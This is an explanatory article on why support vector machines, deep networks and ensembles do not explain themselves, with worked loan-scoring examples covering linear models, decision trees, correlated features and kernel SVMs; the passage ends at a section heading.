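# Why support vector machines, deep neural networks and ensembles do not explain themselves

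## What does it mean for a model to explain itself?

In machine learning, a predictive model is a formula that turns facts about a case into a prediction, such as whether a borrower will repay or whether a scan shows a tumour. People who act on these predictions often want to know the reasons for them. Some kinds of model have a formula that shows the reasons, but with other kinds a person can have the complete formula and still be unable to tell why it produced a particular answer. The best-known of these other kinds are support vector machines, deep neural networks and ensembles.

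Support vector machines, deep neural networks and ensembles are all used in supervised learning, in which a developer starts from past cases with known outcomes. A bank, for example, has records of old loans and knows which borrowers repaid. Each fact that enters the model, such as income or age, is called a feature. The developer chooses a general form for the model's formula, which contains adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets these numbers so that the formula's outputs match the known outcomes as closely as possible. The bank then applies the finished formula to new applicants.

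### One loan, two models

Suppose a bank uses three features: yearly income and existing debt, both in thousands of euros, and years in the current job. (All the numbers here are invented.) A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, together with a constant:

score = −1.0 + 0.05 × income − 0.10 × debt + 0.20 × years in job

The bank lends if the score is zero or more. One applicant earns 40, owes 15 and has been in the same job for two years.

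| Term | Value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | | | −1.0 |
| Income | 40 | 0.05 | +2.0 |
| Debt | 15 | −0.10 | −1.5 |
| Years in job | 2 | 0.20 | +0.4 |
| **Score** | | | **−0.1** |

The score falls just short and the bank refuses. The last column shows why. It also shows what would have changed the outcome, since with a debt of 14 instead of 15 the score would have been exactly zero. Each weight means the same thing for every applicant, so another thousand euros of debt always lowers the score by a tenth of a point, whatever the income. Logistic regression, the usual version for yes-or-no outcomes, adds one step that converts the score into a probability, here about 47.5 per cent. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) notes that the American credit-scoring company FICO uses logistic regression to train its credit models and gives interpretability as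 a reason.

A decision tree replaces the sum with a series of tests. In a tree of depth two, each applicant faces two tests. The first is whether their debt exceeds 12,000 euros. If it does, the bank lends only to applicants who earn at least 50,000; if it does not, the bank lends only to those with at least a year in their job. Our applicant owes 15,000 and earns 40,000, so the bank refuses the loan. The explanation is the path the applicant took through the tree, with debt above 12,000 euros and income below 50,000, and years in the job played no part in it.

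So the two models reject the same person for different reasons, and both explanations are correct because each describes its own model. Neither explanation shows why borrowers default. Several models can predict about equally well and still have different interpretations. Molnar (2025) calls this the Rashomon effect in *Methods Overview*, a chapter of the textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, after the film in which four people give incompatible versions of one murder.

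### Intrinsic and post hoc explanations

In both loan models, the explanation is the calculation written out. This is an intrinsic explanation because a person can read it from the model's formula or structure, without a second model or an added procedure. A post hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure that someone runs after training, such as changing one feature at a time and recording how the output changes. Lipton links intrinsic explanations to the question of how the model works, and post hoc explanations to the question of what else we can learn from it.

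*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of design methods, counts a method as intrinsic if its interpretable components are part of the computation, so that modifying them directly changes the output. The debt weight meets this criterion. Changing it from −0.10 to −0.05 raises the applicant's score from −0.1 to 0.65, which is enough for the loan. Rewriting a post hoc report would not change the decision.

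The border between these two kinds of explanation is still blurry. Suppose we subtract from each contribution in the linear model the average contribution of that feature across the data. If the average applicant owes 10, the debt term becomes −1.5 − (−1.0) = −0.5. Molnar points out that doing this for every feature gives the Shapley values, a way of dividing a prediction among the features that normally counts as post hoc. The two kinds of explanation coincide here because the formula is already a sum with one term per feature. Other formulas may have no such terms.

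### A model that hides nothing

A model can be opaque even when nothing about it is secret, though the phrase "black box" suggests concealment. The appendix to *Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning* (Zschech, Weinzierl and Kraus, 2026) collects definitions from 13 works. One of these, by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, distinguishes black boxes that are too complicated for any human to comprehend from those that are proprietary. A company can solve the problem of secrecy by publishing its model, but not the problem of complexity, which is the one that matters here. The developer of a neural network can print every parameter and still not know why the network made a particular decision.

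Randomness is not why these models fail to explain themselves, either. Training often uses random numbers, but a trained model ordinarily gives the same applicant the same score every time. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, define a model as any fixed function that produces a prediction from an input, given its parameters. They argue that, under this definition, a machine-learned model differs from Newton's laws only in size, specific form and practical details.

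Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue in *What is Interpretability?* that the printout is an explanation. One of their examples is an 18-layer network that grades the density of breast tissue in mammograms. The grade can be deduced from the numbers that encode the image, all of the network's weights, and the rule that the most probable class wins. This deduction has the form that the philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim gave to scientific explanation in the 1940s, in which a conclusion is derived from facts and at least one law. Adding premises makes the derivation longer but no less valid, so on this view a complex explanation is still an explanation, even if its complexity keeps people from understanding it.

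The argument seems right, but it is little help to a refused applicant, and European law requires more. In *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the case of an Austrian customer whom a mobile operator had refused a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit check. The Court held that merely communicating an algorithm is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. The person must be able to understand which personal data were used in the decision and how. The Court added that it could be appropriate to tell the customer how far different data would have led to a different result. With the linear loan model, this can be worked out with one subtraction. In the sense that matters for the three families, a model is opaque if its formula is available but does not serve a person as an explanation.

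### Three levels of transparency

"Serve a person" is still vague. Lipton made it more exact by splitting transparency into three properties, one each for the whole model, its parts and its training.

A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every step to the prediction in reasonable time. Both loan models pass easily. Lipton notes that size can mean the size of the whole model or the length of one calculation, and in trees the two can differ greatly. A full tree of depth 20 has more than a million end points, but each applicant goes through only 20 tests. What counts as reasonable time is subjective, but human cognition is limited enough that people can disagree by only a few orders of magnitude.

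Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) measured this property in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*. They recruited 1,000 people online and analysed the answers of the 930 who passed a simple addition check and reported full effort. Each participant worked through a decision tree, a logistic regression and a tiny neural network, three hidden units wide (a hidden unit is a value computed between input and output). The data were artificial, with at most five features, and guessing would have been right half the time. Of the 930 participants, 717 reached the correct output for the tree, 592 for the logistic regression and 556 for the network. The difference between the last two figures is not statistically significant.

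The difference appeared in a second task, in which participants had to give the new output after a small change to the input. They could see their earlier working but had no blanks for redoing the sums. For logistic regression, 579 answered correctly, but for the network 499 did, which was no better than guessing. People could evidently calculate the output of a very small network without getting a sense of how it depended on the input, and even the calculation took some of them more than half an hour.

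A model is decomposable if each of its inputs, parameters and calculations has a meaning that a person can state. In the loan model, the weight −0.10 means that each thousand euros of debt lowers the score by 0.10, and each test in the tree translates into a plain sentence. If income, debt and job tenure were renamed "feature 1", "feature 2" and "feature 3", with no key, the arithmetic would be just as easy, but nobody could tell what the weights meant.

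Lipton's remaining property, algorithmic transparency, belongs to the training procedure. Plotting the model's total error on past loans for every possible setting of the weights gives an error surface. For a linear model, this surface has a well-understood shape, in the standard case a bowl with one lowest point, and mathematicians can prove that training will reach that point, even on data nobody has seen yet. The training procedures for deep networks work very well in practice, but Lipton could find no way to guarantee in advance that they would work on a new problem. He adds that human beings have none of the three properties.

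### How the levels became a division between models

Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) used Lipton's properties to classify model families in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey of about 400 works. They classed linear and logistic regression, decision trees, nearest-neighbour methods, rule lists, additive models (sums of separate functions, each of one feature) and Bayesian networks as models that can be transparent, and their summary table marks post hoc analysis as "not needed" for these. Tree ensembles, support vector machines and neural networks fail at all three levels of transparency and need post hoc analysis.

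The three opaque families work differently. A kernel support vector machine classifies a new case by its similarity to selected training cases, as measured by a function called the kernel. A deep neural network passes the features through many layers of hidden units, each of which computes a weighted sum and applies a non-linear function to it. An ensemble combines the outputs of multiple base models, often hundreds of decision trees, by voting, averaging or adding.

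In their classification, Barredo Arrieta and colleagues changed the levels in two ways. First, they ordered them so that every simulatable model is also decomposable, and every decomposable model is also algorithmically transparent. A decision tree therefore moves to lower levels as it grows. At first a person can simulate it, later they can only examine it piece by piece, and finally they can only analyse it with mathematics. Second, they widened the lowest level, algorithmic transparency, from the behaviour of training to the user's understanding of how the model gets from input to output.

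Under Lipton's own definitions, the stacking does not hold. The loan score with nameless features is simulatable but not decomposable. The tiny network in the experiment by Slack and colleagues was simulatable for most participants, though its training is not guaranteed to find the best weights. The widening matters more for the opaque families. Training a standard support vector machine, like fitting a linear model, cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally best, so the machine has a good claim to algorithmic transparency on Lipton's criterion. In the survey's table, it gets a cross for algorithmic transparency, as a deep network does.

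Belle and Papantonis (2020), in *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning*, reproduce much the same table but treat the division between transparent and opaque models as a convention. They observe that a neural network with no hidden layers could be simple enough to simulate, but neural networks are classed as opaque because hardly anyone uses ones that simple. Models classed as transparent can also lose the properties that make them so. For example, a linear model with thousands of terms is too long for anyone to work through.

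There is also no agreed definition of "interpretable" to settle borderline cases. Lipton complained about this in 2016, and *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing* (2025) still reports no consensus, although linear models, standard trees and additive models are widely accepted as interpretable in actuarial work. Zschech and colleagues gathered several definitions, including one that equates interpretability with explainability and another that separates them firmly, as well as Rudin's view that no all-purpose definition can exist. Gambhir and colleagues use "interpretability" for a model's structure and "explainability" for its link to scientific knowledge, but leave open whether these are good definitions. Some of the disagreement is about whose understanding counts. Schwalbe and Finzel's *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021),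 which draws on more than 50 earlier surveys, states that an interpretable model needs no additional method to explain it unless its structure is too complex for the person trying to understand it.

Lipton argued that anyone who calls a model interpretable should first give a specific definition of the term. The same applies to calling a model opaque, so each claim of opacity below specifies which level of transparency the model lacks.

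## When do even linear models and decision trees stop explaining themselves?

The bank's linear score has three features, and its tree puts each applicant through two tests. Most models in use are larger, and their features are often correlated or come from earlier calculations. A person can read every weight in such a model, or every test on a path, and still not learn the reason for a decision, and will sometimes infer the wrong one.

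### Too many terms

Suppose the bank replaces its three features with 5,000, one for each type of transaction in the applicant's account. The formula is still a weighted sum, but at ten seconds per term, working out one applicant's score by hand takes almost 14 hours. The model is no longer simulatable, although each weight still has its own meaning.

The largest terms in a linear model may not explain its decision. If the ten largest contributions all favour a loan applicant and add up to +0.9, but the other 4,990 average −0.0002 each and total about −1.0, the score is about −0.1 and the bank refuses the loan. A letter listing the ten largest contributions would then include only factors in the applicant's favour and would not explain the refusal.

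Researchers often measure a model's size by its sparsity, such as the number of non-zero weights in a linear model or the number of end points in a tree. These counts can't be used to compare models from different families. *Learning Optimal Fair Decision Trees* (Jo, Aghaei and colleagues, 2023) proposes a measure that can, called decision complexity, which is the smallest number of parameters a classifier needs to make a prediction for a new case. For a linear model this is the number of features, plus one if there is a constant, and for a neural network it is the number of connections. The bank's new score therefore has a complexity of at least 5,000. A neural network with ten features, 20 hidden units and one output has 10 × 20 + 20 = 220 connections, so the network is far simpler by this measure.

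Lipton had already argued that very large linear models, unwieldy rule lists and deep trees could all be less transparent than a compact neural network. But a parameter count doesn't measure how hard each parameter is to follow. By count, the loan tree, with seven nodes (three tests and four end points), is more complex than the original loan score, with four parameters. Yet in the experiment by Slack and colleagues, people did better with a tree than with a logistic regression.

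### Features with no plain meaning

A short formula can fail too. Developers often combine features before training, for instance because the original ones overlap. Suppose the bank's developer turns income and debt into two new features:

A = 0.6 × income + 0.8 × debt

B = 0.8 × income − 0.6 × debt

score = −1.0 − 0.05 × A + 0.10 × B + 0.20 × years in job

The applicant who earns 40, owes 15 and has two years in the job now has A = 36 and B = 23. Their contributions are −1.8 and +2.3, and the score is again −0.1. This formula gives every applicant the same score as the original one, but the bank would now explain that A lowered this applicant's score by 1.8 points. Since A rises with income and has a negative weight, a reader might conclude that the bank penalises high earners.

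In this case, some algebra recovers the original weights. Income enters through both new features, so its total weight is −0.05 × 0.6 + 0.10 × 0.8 = 0.05, as before. This works only for a reader who knows how the new features were built, and only because each is a weighted sum of the original ones. If the developer had used debt divided by income, another thousand euros of debt would raise the ratio by 0.025 for someone earning 40,000 and by half as much for someone earning 80,000, so debt would no longer have the same effect for everyone. The model stays simulatable, since the sum is as short as before, but it stops being decomposable.

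### Weights on correlated features

Correlated features are harder to notice because the formula can be short and every input can have a familiar name. In Lipton's example of a flu risk model, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes signs of old age, infancy or a weak immune system.

The arithmetic is simple if all variables have the same spread. With a single feature, the weight then equals the feature's correlation with the outcome. With two features, the weight of the first follows from three correlations, by a formula set out in *Simpson's Paradox is suppression, but Lord's Paradox is neither*, a correction to an earlier epidemiology paper:

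weight₁ = (r₁ − r₂ × r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the correlations of the two features with the outcome, and r₁₂ is their correlation with each other. Suppose frail people catch flu more often and get vaccinated more often, so that vaccination correlates at +0.10 with flu. Frailty correlates at 0.40 with flu and 0.50 with vaccination. On its own, vaccination gets a weight of +0.10. Adding frailty to the model changes that weight to (0.10 − 0.40 × 0.50) / (1 − 0.25), or about −0.13, and both weights are correct for their own formulas.

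A feature can even get a large weight when it has no connection with the outcome. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, describe two sensors recording brain activity. The first picks up the signal of interest together with interference, such as the heartbeat. The second picks up only the interference. With invented readings, four measurements might look like this:

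| Signal | Heartbeat | Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 | Sensor 1 − sensor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Sensor 2 alone is useless, because it gives the same readings whether or not the signal is present. Sensor 1 alone is unreliable, since it reads 3 in one case with the signal and 5 in another without it. Subtracting sensor 2 from sensor 1 recovers the signal exactly. The best linear model therefore gives them weights of 1 and −1, so sensor 2 counts as much as sensor 1. Statisticians call a feature like sensor 2, which improves the prediction by cancelling noise in another feature, a suppressor variable.

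In a second example from the same paper, two groups of measurements differ on average in sensor 1 but not in sensor 2, and the noise in the two sensors is correlated. Sensor 1 alone has a correlation of 0.83 with the group label, and sensor 2 alone has 0.04. The best linear combination of the two reaches 0.92, but it gives sensor 2 twice the weight of sensor 1. Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who relied on such weights might cut in the wrong place.

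They also offer a correction for linear models, which multiplies the weights by the covariance of the data (a table of how much the features vary, separately and together). In the second example, the noise has a variance of 1.02 in sensor 1 and 0.15 in sensor 2, with a covariance of −0.30 between them. Applying this table to the weights 1 and 2 gives 1.02 × 1 − 0.30 × 2 = 0.42 for sensor 1 and −0.30 × 1 + 0.15 × 2 = 0 for sensor 2, which correctly places the signal in sensor 1 only. However, the covariance comes from the data and is not part of the model's formula, so an explanation that needs it is no longer intrinsic.

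### What the model does and what is true of the world

The weight of −1 on sensor 2 means that the model's output always falls by exactly one if sensor 2 reads one unit higher and sensor 1 stays the same. A reader could also take the weight to mean that sensor 2 has something to do with the signal, which is false.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, argue that simple models share this problem with post hoc methods, because the usual way of reading weights assumes that the features are independent. One of their examples is a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good model has to correct for age. Suppose the normal value is 100 plus half the patient's age. A reading of 135 is then 20 too high for a 30-year-old and normal for a 70-year-old. A model that makes this correction has a negative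 weight on age, but that does not mean older people are at less risk of the disease. Using fewer features does not reliably prevent this misreading, since any feature that remains may still be a suppressor, as age is here.

This also matters for audits, because an auditor cannot tell from a hiring model's formula alone whether a non-zero weight on sex makes the model discriminate. That is the obvious reading, but according to the 2026 paper, the weight might instead remove an irrelevant influence of sex from another feature.

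None of this affects the first claim, which is the one a refused applicant usually needs. The debt weight of −0.10 correctly gives the change in the score if the debt entry were different, but it does not show whether paying off debt would make the applicant more likely to repay the loan. Even the first claim is narrower than it seems, because it holds only when one entry changes and the others stay fixed. In the sensor example, a stronger heartbeat raises both readings equally and leaves the output unchanged.

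### Tests that the decision did not need

A path through a decision tree can mislead readers by including conditions that did not affect the result. Suppose a bank lends to anyone who has a guarantor or owns a home. Its tree checks for a guarantor first and, if there is none, checks for a home. An applicant with a home and no guarantor gets the loan, and the path is "no guarantor, owns a home". This path accurately records the tests, but the applicant would have got the loan with or without a guarantor. A reader might wrongly think the missing guarantor counted in the applicant's favour.

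In *On Explaining Decision Trees*, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2020) measured how often this happens. They compared each path with a sufficient reason, a set of feature values that fixes the decision whatever the other features are, and required that no value in the set could be left out. One of their small examples has four yes-or-no features, and the answer is yes if the first two or the last two are both present. For a case that has every feature except the second, the tree tests all four, although the last two alone make the answer yes.

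They then trained trees on public datasets with two programs. One, from the company Interpretable AI, searches for optimal trees, and they limited it to six tests per path. The other, ITI (Incremental Tree Induction), grows deeper trees.

| | Interpretable AI | ITI |
|---|---|---|
| Paths with an unneeded test, average | 32.1% | 46.9% |
| Feature space covered by these paths, average | 20.1% | 37.7% |
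| Feature space covered by these paths, highest | 89% | 98% |
| Paths with an unneeded test, "lending" dataset | 73% | 69% |

The feature space contains every possible combination of feature values, including many that no real applicant has, so the share of real applicants who would receive a padded explanation could be higher or lower than these figures.

Better training does not solve the problem of unnecessary tests in decision trees. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) proves that for some rules, every accurate tree has paths with such tests. For example, if any one of 20 conditions is enough for a loan, an applicant who meets only the last condition tested goes through 20 tests, 19 of them unnecessary, whatever order the tree uses. The paper also examines published trees from programs designed to find small, accurate ones. Between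 55 and 75 per cent of the paths in these trees had unnecessary tests, and one path used five tests where two would have been enough.

A program can quickly remove the unnecessary tests from a path. It drops each test in turn and checks whether the applicant could then get a different decision. If not, the test stays out. In the 2020 experiments, this took an average of 0.06 seconds per tree for Interpretable AI's trees and 0.29 seconds for ITI's. *Formally Explaining Decision Tree Models with Answer Set Programming* (Takemura, Otani and Inoue, 2026) uses a general-purpose logic solver to compute sufficient reasons for both single trees and forests.

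Even a shortened path may not be the only reason for a decision. In the bank's original tree, an applicant who owes 15,000 euros, earns 60,000 and has been in the same job for two years follows the path "debt above 12,000, income at least 50,000", and neither test can be dropped. But the applicant's income and job tenure together would also have secured the loan, whatever the debt, and no path in the tree contains both features.

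Izza and colleagues conclude from their results that decision trees should not count as interpretable if interpretability means short explanations. The trees are still simulatable and decomposable, because a person can follow a path of five tests even when two would do, and can put each test into a plain sentence. But some of the tests on the path may not have helped decide the case, and none of Lipton's three levels covers the difference between those that did and those that didn't. This matters most when someone acts on the explanation, as when a doctor looks at a symptom that is on the path but made no difference to the diagnosis.

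### One applicant or all of them

Linear models have a similar gap between the score and the decision. Suppose a bank awards 6 points for owning a home, 4 for a permanent job, 2 for savings and 1 for a landline telephone, and lends at 6 points or more. If an applicant has a home and a landline, we can easily check whether the home alone is a sufficient reason for the loan by giving every other feature its worst value, which is zero points here, and adding up the points. The total is 6, so the home is enough.

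A landline can change the decision on an applicant only if their other features add up to exactly 5, and no combination of 6, 4 and 2 does. So although the landline has a weight in the formula, nobody will ever get or lose a loan because of it. There are only eight combinations to check with three other features, but more than a million billion with 50.

*Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) proves that this difference is general. For linear models with yes-or-no features and a threshold, like the points system, a computer can quickly find the smallest sufficient reason for one case. But checking whether a set of features is sufficient for every case is so hard that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no method is fast for all such models. For decision trees, explaining all cases is easier than explaining one. The smallest set of features that is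 sufficient for all cases is easy to find, because a model has only one such set that cannot be reduced further. A single case can have a huge number of sets that are sufficient and cannot be reduced, and finding the smallest is hard, although finding any one of them is easy.

The result for linear models is about the worst case. When the weights are small whole numbers, a program can list the possible totals and quickly determine whether a feature can ever change a decision. The result is also about decisions rather than scores. The debt weight in the loan score and the set of features that can ever change a decision are both facts about every applicant, but only the debt weight can be read from the formula.

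### Linear models against deep networks

Lipton argued that linear models are not strictly more interpretable than deep neural networks, because the comparison depends on the level of transparency. He thought linear models had an uncontroversial advantage in algorithmic transparency. But they lose their advantage in simulatability when they have too many features, and in decomposability when their features are heavily engineered. Deep networks tend to use raw or lightly processed data, so at least their inputs mean something to a person. Linear models often need engineered features to predict as well. Lipton cites a study of medical records in which linear models came close to the performance of recurrent neural networks (a type designed for sequences) only by giving up decomposability. Choosing between linear models and deep networks therefore often means choosing between algorithmic transparency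 and decomposability.

This overstates how interpretable deep networks are, because decomposability requires meaningful parameters and calculations as well as the meaningful inputs that raw data supplies. But he is right that being linear guarantees very little, and the same is true of being a decision tree. Whether either kind of model explains itself depends on its size, what its features mean to the reader and what question the reader is asking.

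To that extent, linear models and decision trees differ from the opaque families in degree, but they also fail in different ways. People could follow the 5,000-term score again if it were cut to three familiar features. The neural network in the experiment by Slack and colleagues was already tiny, and people still could not tell how its output depended on the input.

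## Why does a support vector machine with a kernel lose its feature weights?

The simplest support vector machine is a linear model with one weight per feature, so people can read it as easily as the bank's loan score. Developers often add a similarity function, called a kernel, so that the machine can learn rules that a weighted sum of features cannot express. The finished formula then has weights for past cases instead of features.

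### The linear machine

Suppose a bank has records of four past borrowers, with income and debt in tens of thousands of euros. (The numbers are again invented.)

| Borrower | Income | Debt | Outcome | Label y | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | Repaid | +1 | 0.4 |
| B | 2 | 2 | Defaulted | −1 | 0.4 |
| C | 6 | 1 | Repaid | +1 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 3 | Defaulted | −1 | 0 |

A straight line can separate the borrowers who repaid from those who defaulted, and many different lines would do. A support vector machine uses the line that stays as far as possible from the nearest borrowers on either side. The empty strip around this line is the margin. The formula is

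f(x) = w · x + b

where x is the list of an applicant's features, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. The dot stands for the inner product, which multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. Training scales the formula so that the nearest past cases score exactly +1 or −1. As Pal explains in *Kernel Methods in Remote Sensing* (2011), the distance from the line to these cases is then 1/‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The widest margin therefore comes from the smallest weights that still give everyone who repaid at least +1 and everyone who defaulted at most −1.

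Here A and B are the closest pair with different outcomes, and the best line runs halfway between them:

f(x) = 0.8 × income − 0.4 × debt − 1.8

A new applicant who earns 30,000 euros and owes 20,000 scores 2.4 − 0.8 − 1.8 = −0.2, so the bank refuses the loan. In real data the two groups usually overlap, so the standard support vector machine lets some cases fall short of the margin and adds a penalty for each shortfall. A setting called C controls the size of the penalty.

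### From features to past cases

Training programs usually solve an equivalent problem, the dual, which gives each past case a number α. These numbers determine the weights:

w = Σ αᵢ yᵢ xᵢ

The sum runs over all past cases. In the example, the weight on income is 0.4 × 4 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, and the weight on debt is 0.4 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.4. C and D have an α of zero, so the bank could delete their records and get the same formula. A and B, the cases with a non-zero α, are the support vectors.

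Putting this expression for w into the formula gives

f(x) = Σ αᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ · x) + b

The new applicant's inner product is 14 with A and 10 with B. The score is 0.4 × 14 − 0.4 × 10 − 1.8 = −0.2, as before, but the calculation used no feature weights. With a linear machine, it doesn't matter which version the bank keeps, because anyone can recover the weights by collecting the terms by feature.

In the dual, past cases appear only inside inner products, both in training and in prediction. A developer can therefore replace the inner product with a kernel K:

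f(x) = Σ αᵢ yᵢ K(xᵢ, x) + b

A valid kernel equals an inner product in an expanded feature space, where each case has a longer list of features computed from the original ones, such as squares and products. The machine is still linear in that space and has a weight for every expanded feature. But the program never has to calculate these weights or the expanded features, because the kernel gives the inner product directly. This shortcut is called the kernel trick. The trained machine consists of the support vectors, their α values and labels, the kernel and the constant b, none of which is a weight on income or debt.

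### A kernel machine worked out by hand

A person can recover the hidden weights if the kernel is small enough. Suppose a bank records whether each loan is in euros (+1) or Swiss francs (−1), and whether the borrower's salary is in euros (+1) or francs (−1). The bank labels a loan risky (+1) if the two currencies differ and safe (−1) if they match. This gives four possible cases.

No linear model can learn this rule. The two risky cases are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Their feature values sum to zero, so their linear scores sum to 2b. The scores of the two safe cases also sum to 2b. To classify all four cases correctly, this total would have to be positive for the risky pair and negative for the safe pair.

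Now take the kernel K(x, z) = (1 + x · z)². Each case has an inner product of 2 with itself, which gives a kernel value of 9. With any other case the inner product is 0 or −2, and the kernel value is 1 either way. Training looks for the α values that maximise

Σ αᵢ − ½ Σ Σ αᵢ αⱼ yᵢ yⱼ K(xᵢ, xⱼ)

where no α is negative and the α values of the risky cases add up to the same total as those of the safe cases. The four cases are symmetrical, so we can try the same value a for all of them. In the double sum, the four pairings of a case with itself contribute 4 × 9 = 36. The four ordered pairs of different cases with the same label add 4, and the eight with opposite labels subtract 8, for a total of 32. The expression becomes 4a − 16a², which is largest when a = 1/8. With b = 0, every case then scores exactly its own label, which confirms that this is the best solution.

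The formula is now

f(x) = ⅛ [(1 + x₁ − x₂)² + (1 − x₁ + x₂)² − (1 + x₁ + x₂)² − (1 − x₁ − x₂)²]

The first two squares add up to 2 + 2(x₁ − x₂)², and the last two to 2 + 2(x₁ + x₂)². Their difference is −8x₁x₂, so the whole formula reduces to

f(x) = −x₁x₂

The score is positive exactly when the signs differ, so we have recovered the bank's rule from four α values. The expanded space has six features (a constant, x₁, x₂, their squares and their product), and only the product has a nonzero weight. The loan currency has no weight of its own because its effect depends on the salary. Switching the loan to francs lowers the risk for someone paid in francs and raises it for someone paid in euros. A single number for the loan currency would be wrong for half of the borrowers, but the formula as a whole is easy to read.

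### Kernels that are too large to unpack

The same kernel with 50 features has 1,326 expanded features, including 1,225 products of two different features, and all of them could have non-zero weights. The number grows quickly with the degree. *Structural interpretability in SVMs with truncated orthogonal polynomial kernels* (Soto-Larrosa, Torrado and Huertas, 2026) uses kernels that multiply together powers of the features, up to a chosen degree in each. With six features and degree five, each feature can have any power from 0 to 5, which gives 6⁶ = 46,656 coefficients. Each can be calculated exactly from the α values, but there are too many for a person to read.

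The popular Gaussian kernel has no complete list of coefficients to print. Its formula is

K(x, z) = exp(−γ‖x − z‖²)

The value is 1 for two identical cases and falls towards zero as the distance between them grows, at a speed set by γ. Its expanded space has infinitely many dimensions, as Christmann and Hable note in *Support Vector Machines for Additive Models* (2010). For the four currency cases with γ = 0.25, each α is about 2.5, and the sum simplifies to

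f(x) = −10 × exp(−(x₁² + x₂² + 2)/4) × sinh(x₁/2) × sinh(x₂/2)

The function sinh has the same sign as its input, so this machine makes the same decisions as −x₁x₂ everywhere. But its score, written in powers of the features, is an infinite series. The terms combine into the compact sinh formula only because the four cases are so symmetrical. They don't combine this way for several hundred borrowers scattered irregularly over ten features.

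### Why a list of support vectors explains little

If the bank cannot recover the weights, it could still show an applicant the past cases that its formula uses. Van Belle, Van Calster and colleagues (2016) point out in *Explaining Support Vector Machines* that this resembles the way doctors reason from earlier patients. The currency example shows the weakness of such a list. A loan in euros to someone paid in francs scores 1, of which 1.125 comes from the identical past case. The other three cases contribute +0.125, −0.125 and −0.125. The bank could truthfully say that the loan closely resembles a past risky loan, but the borrower would not learn that the currency mismatch was the reason.

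The list also tends to be very long. In *Sparseness of Support Vector Machines*, Steinwart (2003) proved that the number of support vectors should be expected to grow in proportion to the amount of data when the problem is noisy, meaning that cases with the same features can have different outcomes. Even the best possible rule makes some errors on such a problem, and its error rate is called the Bayes risk. In a shorter paper with almost the same title, Steinwart showed that for a standard machine with a Gaussian kernel, the share of training cases that become support vectors tends towards twice the Bayes risk, under some technical conditions on the data and settings.

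The doubling comes from how the machine penalises errors. With n training cases and a suitable scaling, no α can exceed 1/n, and the α values add up to at least the average penalty. Given enough data, a borrower who defaults against the general pattern scores near +1 instead of the required −1, which gives a penalty of about 2. If a share R of the cases goes against the pattern, the average penalty is close to 2R. Each support vector adds at most 1/n to the total, so the machine needs at least about 2R × n of them.

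If a bank has 100,000 past loans and the best possible rule would misclassify about 5 per cent of them, the bank should expect around 10,000 support vectors. Every training case on the wrong side of the boundary is a support vector, so about half of these would be loans that the machine misclassifies, which makes them poor examples to show an applicant.

Other versions of the machine keep even more cases. Steinwart found that when the penalty is the square of the shortfall, the share of training cases kept tends towards the probability of drawing a case whose outcome is at all uncertain. This probability can be 100 per cent even when the Bayes risk is tiny. A least-squares version uses almost every training case.

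For data without noise, however, the share can fall to zero if the constant b is fixed at zero. And if the expanded space has a finite number of dimensions, the formula never needs more terms than that number, however many support vectors the training program returns. Soto-Larrosa and colleagues trained a machine on 1,200 artificial points, labelled by whether the product of two features was above or below its median, much like the currency rule. The machine had 185 support vectors, but its expanded space had only nine dimensions. A reader would learn far more about this machine from a list of nine coefficients than from 185 past cases.

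### Kernels built from one feature at a time

A developer who wants to keep the features separate can choose a kernel that does so from the start. Christmann and Hable add up kernels that each use only one feature:

K(x, z) = K₁(x₁, z₁) + K₂(x₂, z₂) + …

We can then collect the terms by feature, as in the linear machine. The terms with K₁ add up to a function of the first feature alone, those with K₂ to a function of the second, and so on. The result is an additive model, which has a curve for each feature where a linear model has a weight. A reader can plot these curves.

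One example uses 3,082 rents in Munich to predict the median rent per square metre. The flat's size and year of construction each get a Gaussian kernel, and two yes-or-no features for the quality of the area get linear ones. Compared with a standard area, a good area adds 1.38 Deutschmarks per square metre and one of the best areas adds 3.46, whatever the size or age of the flat. The fitted rents are fairly stable for buildings up to about 1960 and rise for newer ones, and small flats cost more per square metre than larger ones. A support vector machine with Gaussian kernels can therefore still be readable, but the separate curves for size and year of construction are lost when one Gaussian kernel takes in all the features together.

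The restriction can improve predictions. In simulations where the true rule was additive, Christmann and Hable found that additive machines predicted better than one with an ordinary Gaussian kernel on small and moderate samples, though they did not tune the machines' settings. But an additive machine cannot learn the currency rule. Each value of each feature occurs once among the risky cases and once among the safe ones, so the risky pair and the safe pair would again have the same total score.

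### Drawing the machine on one page

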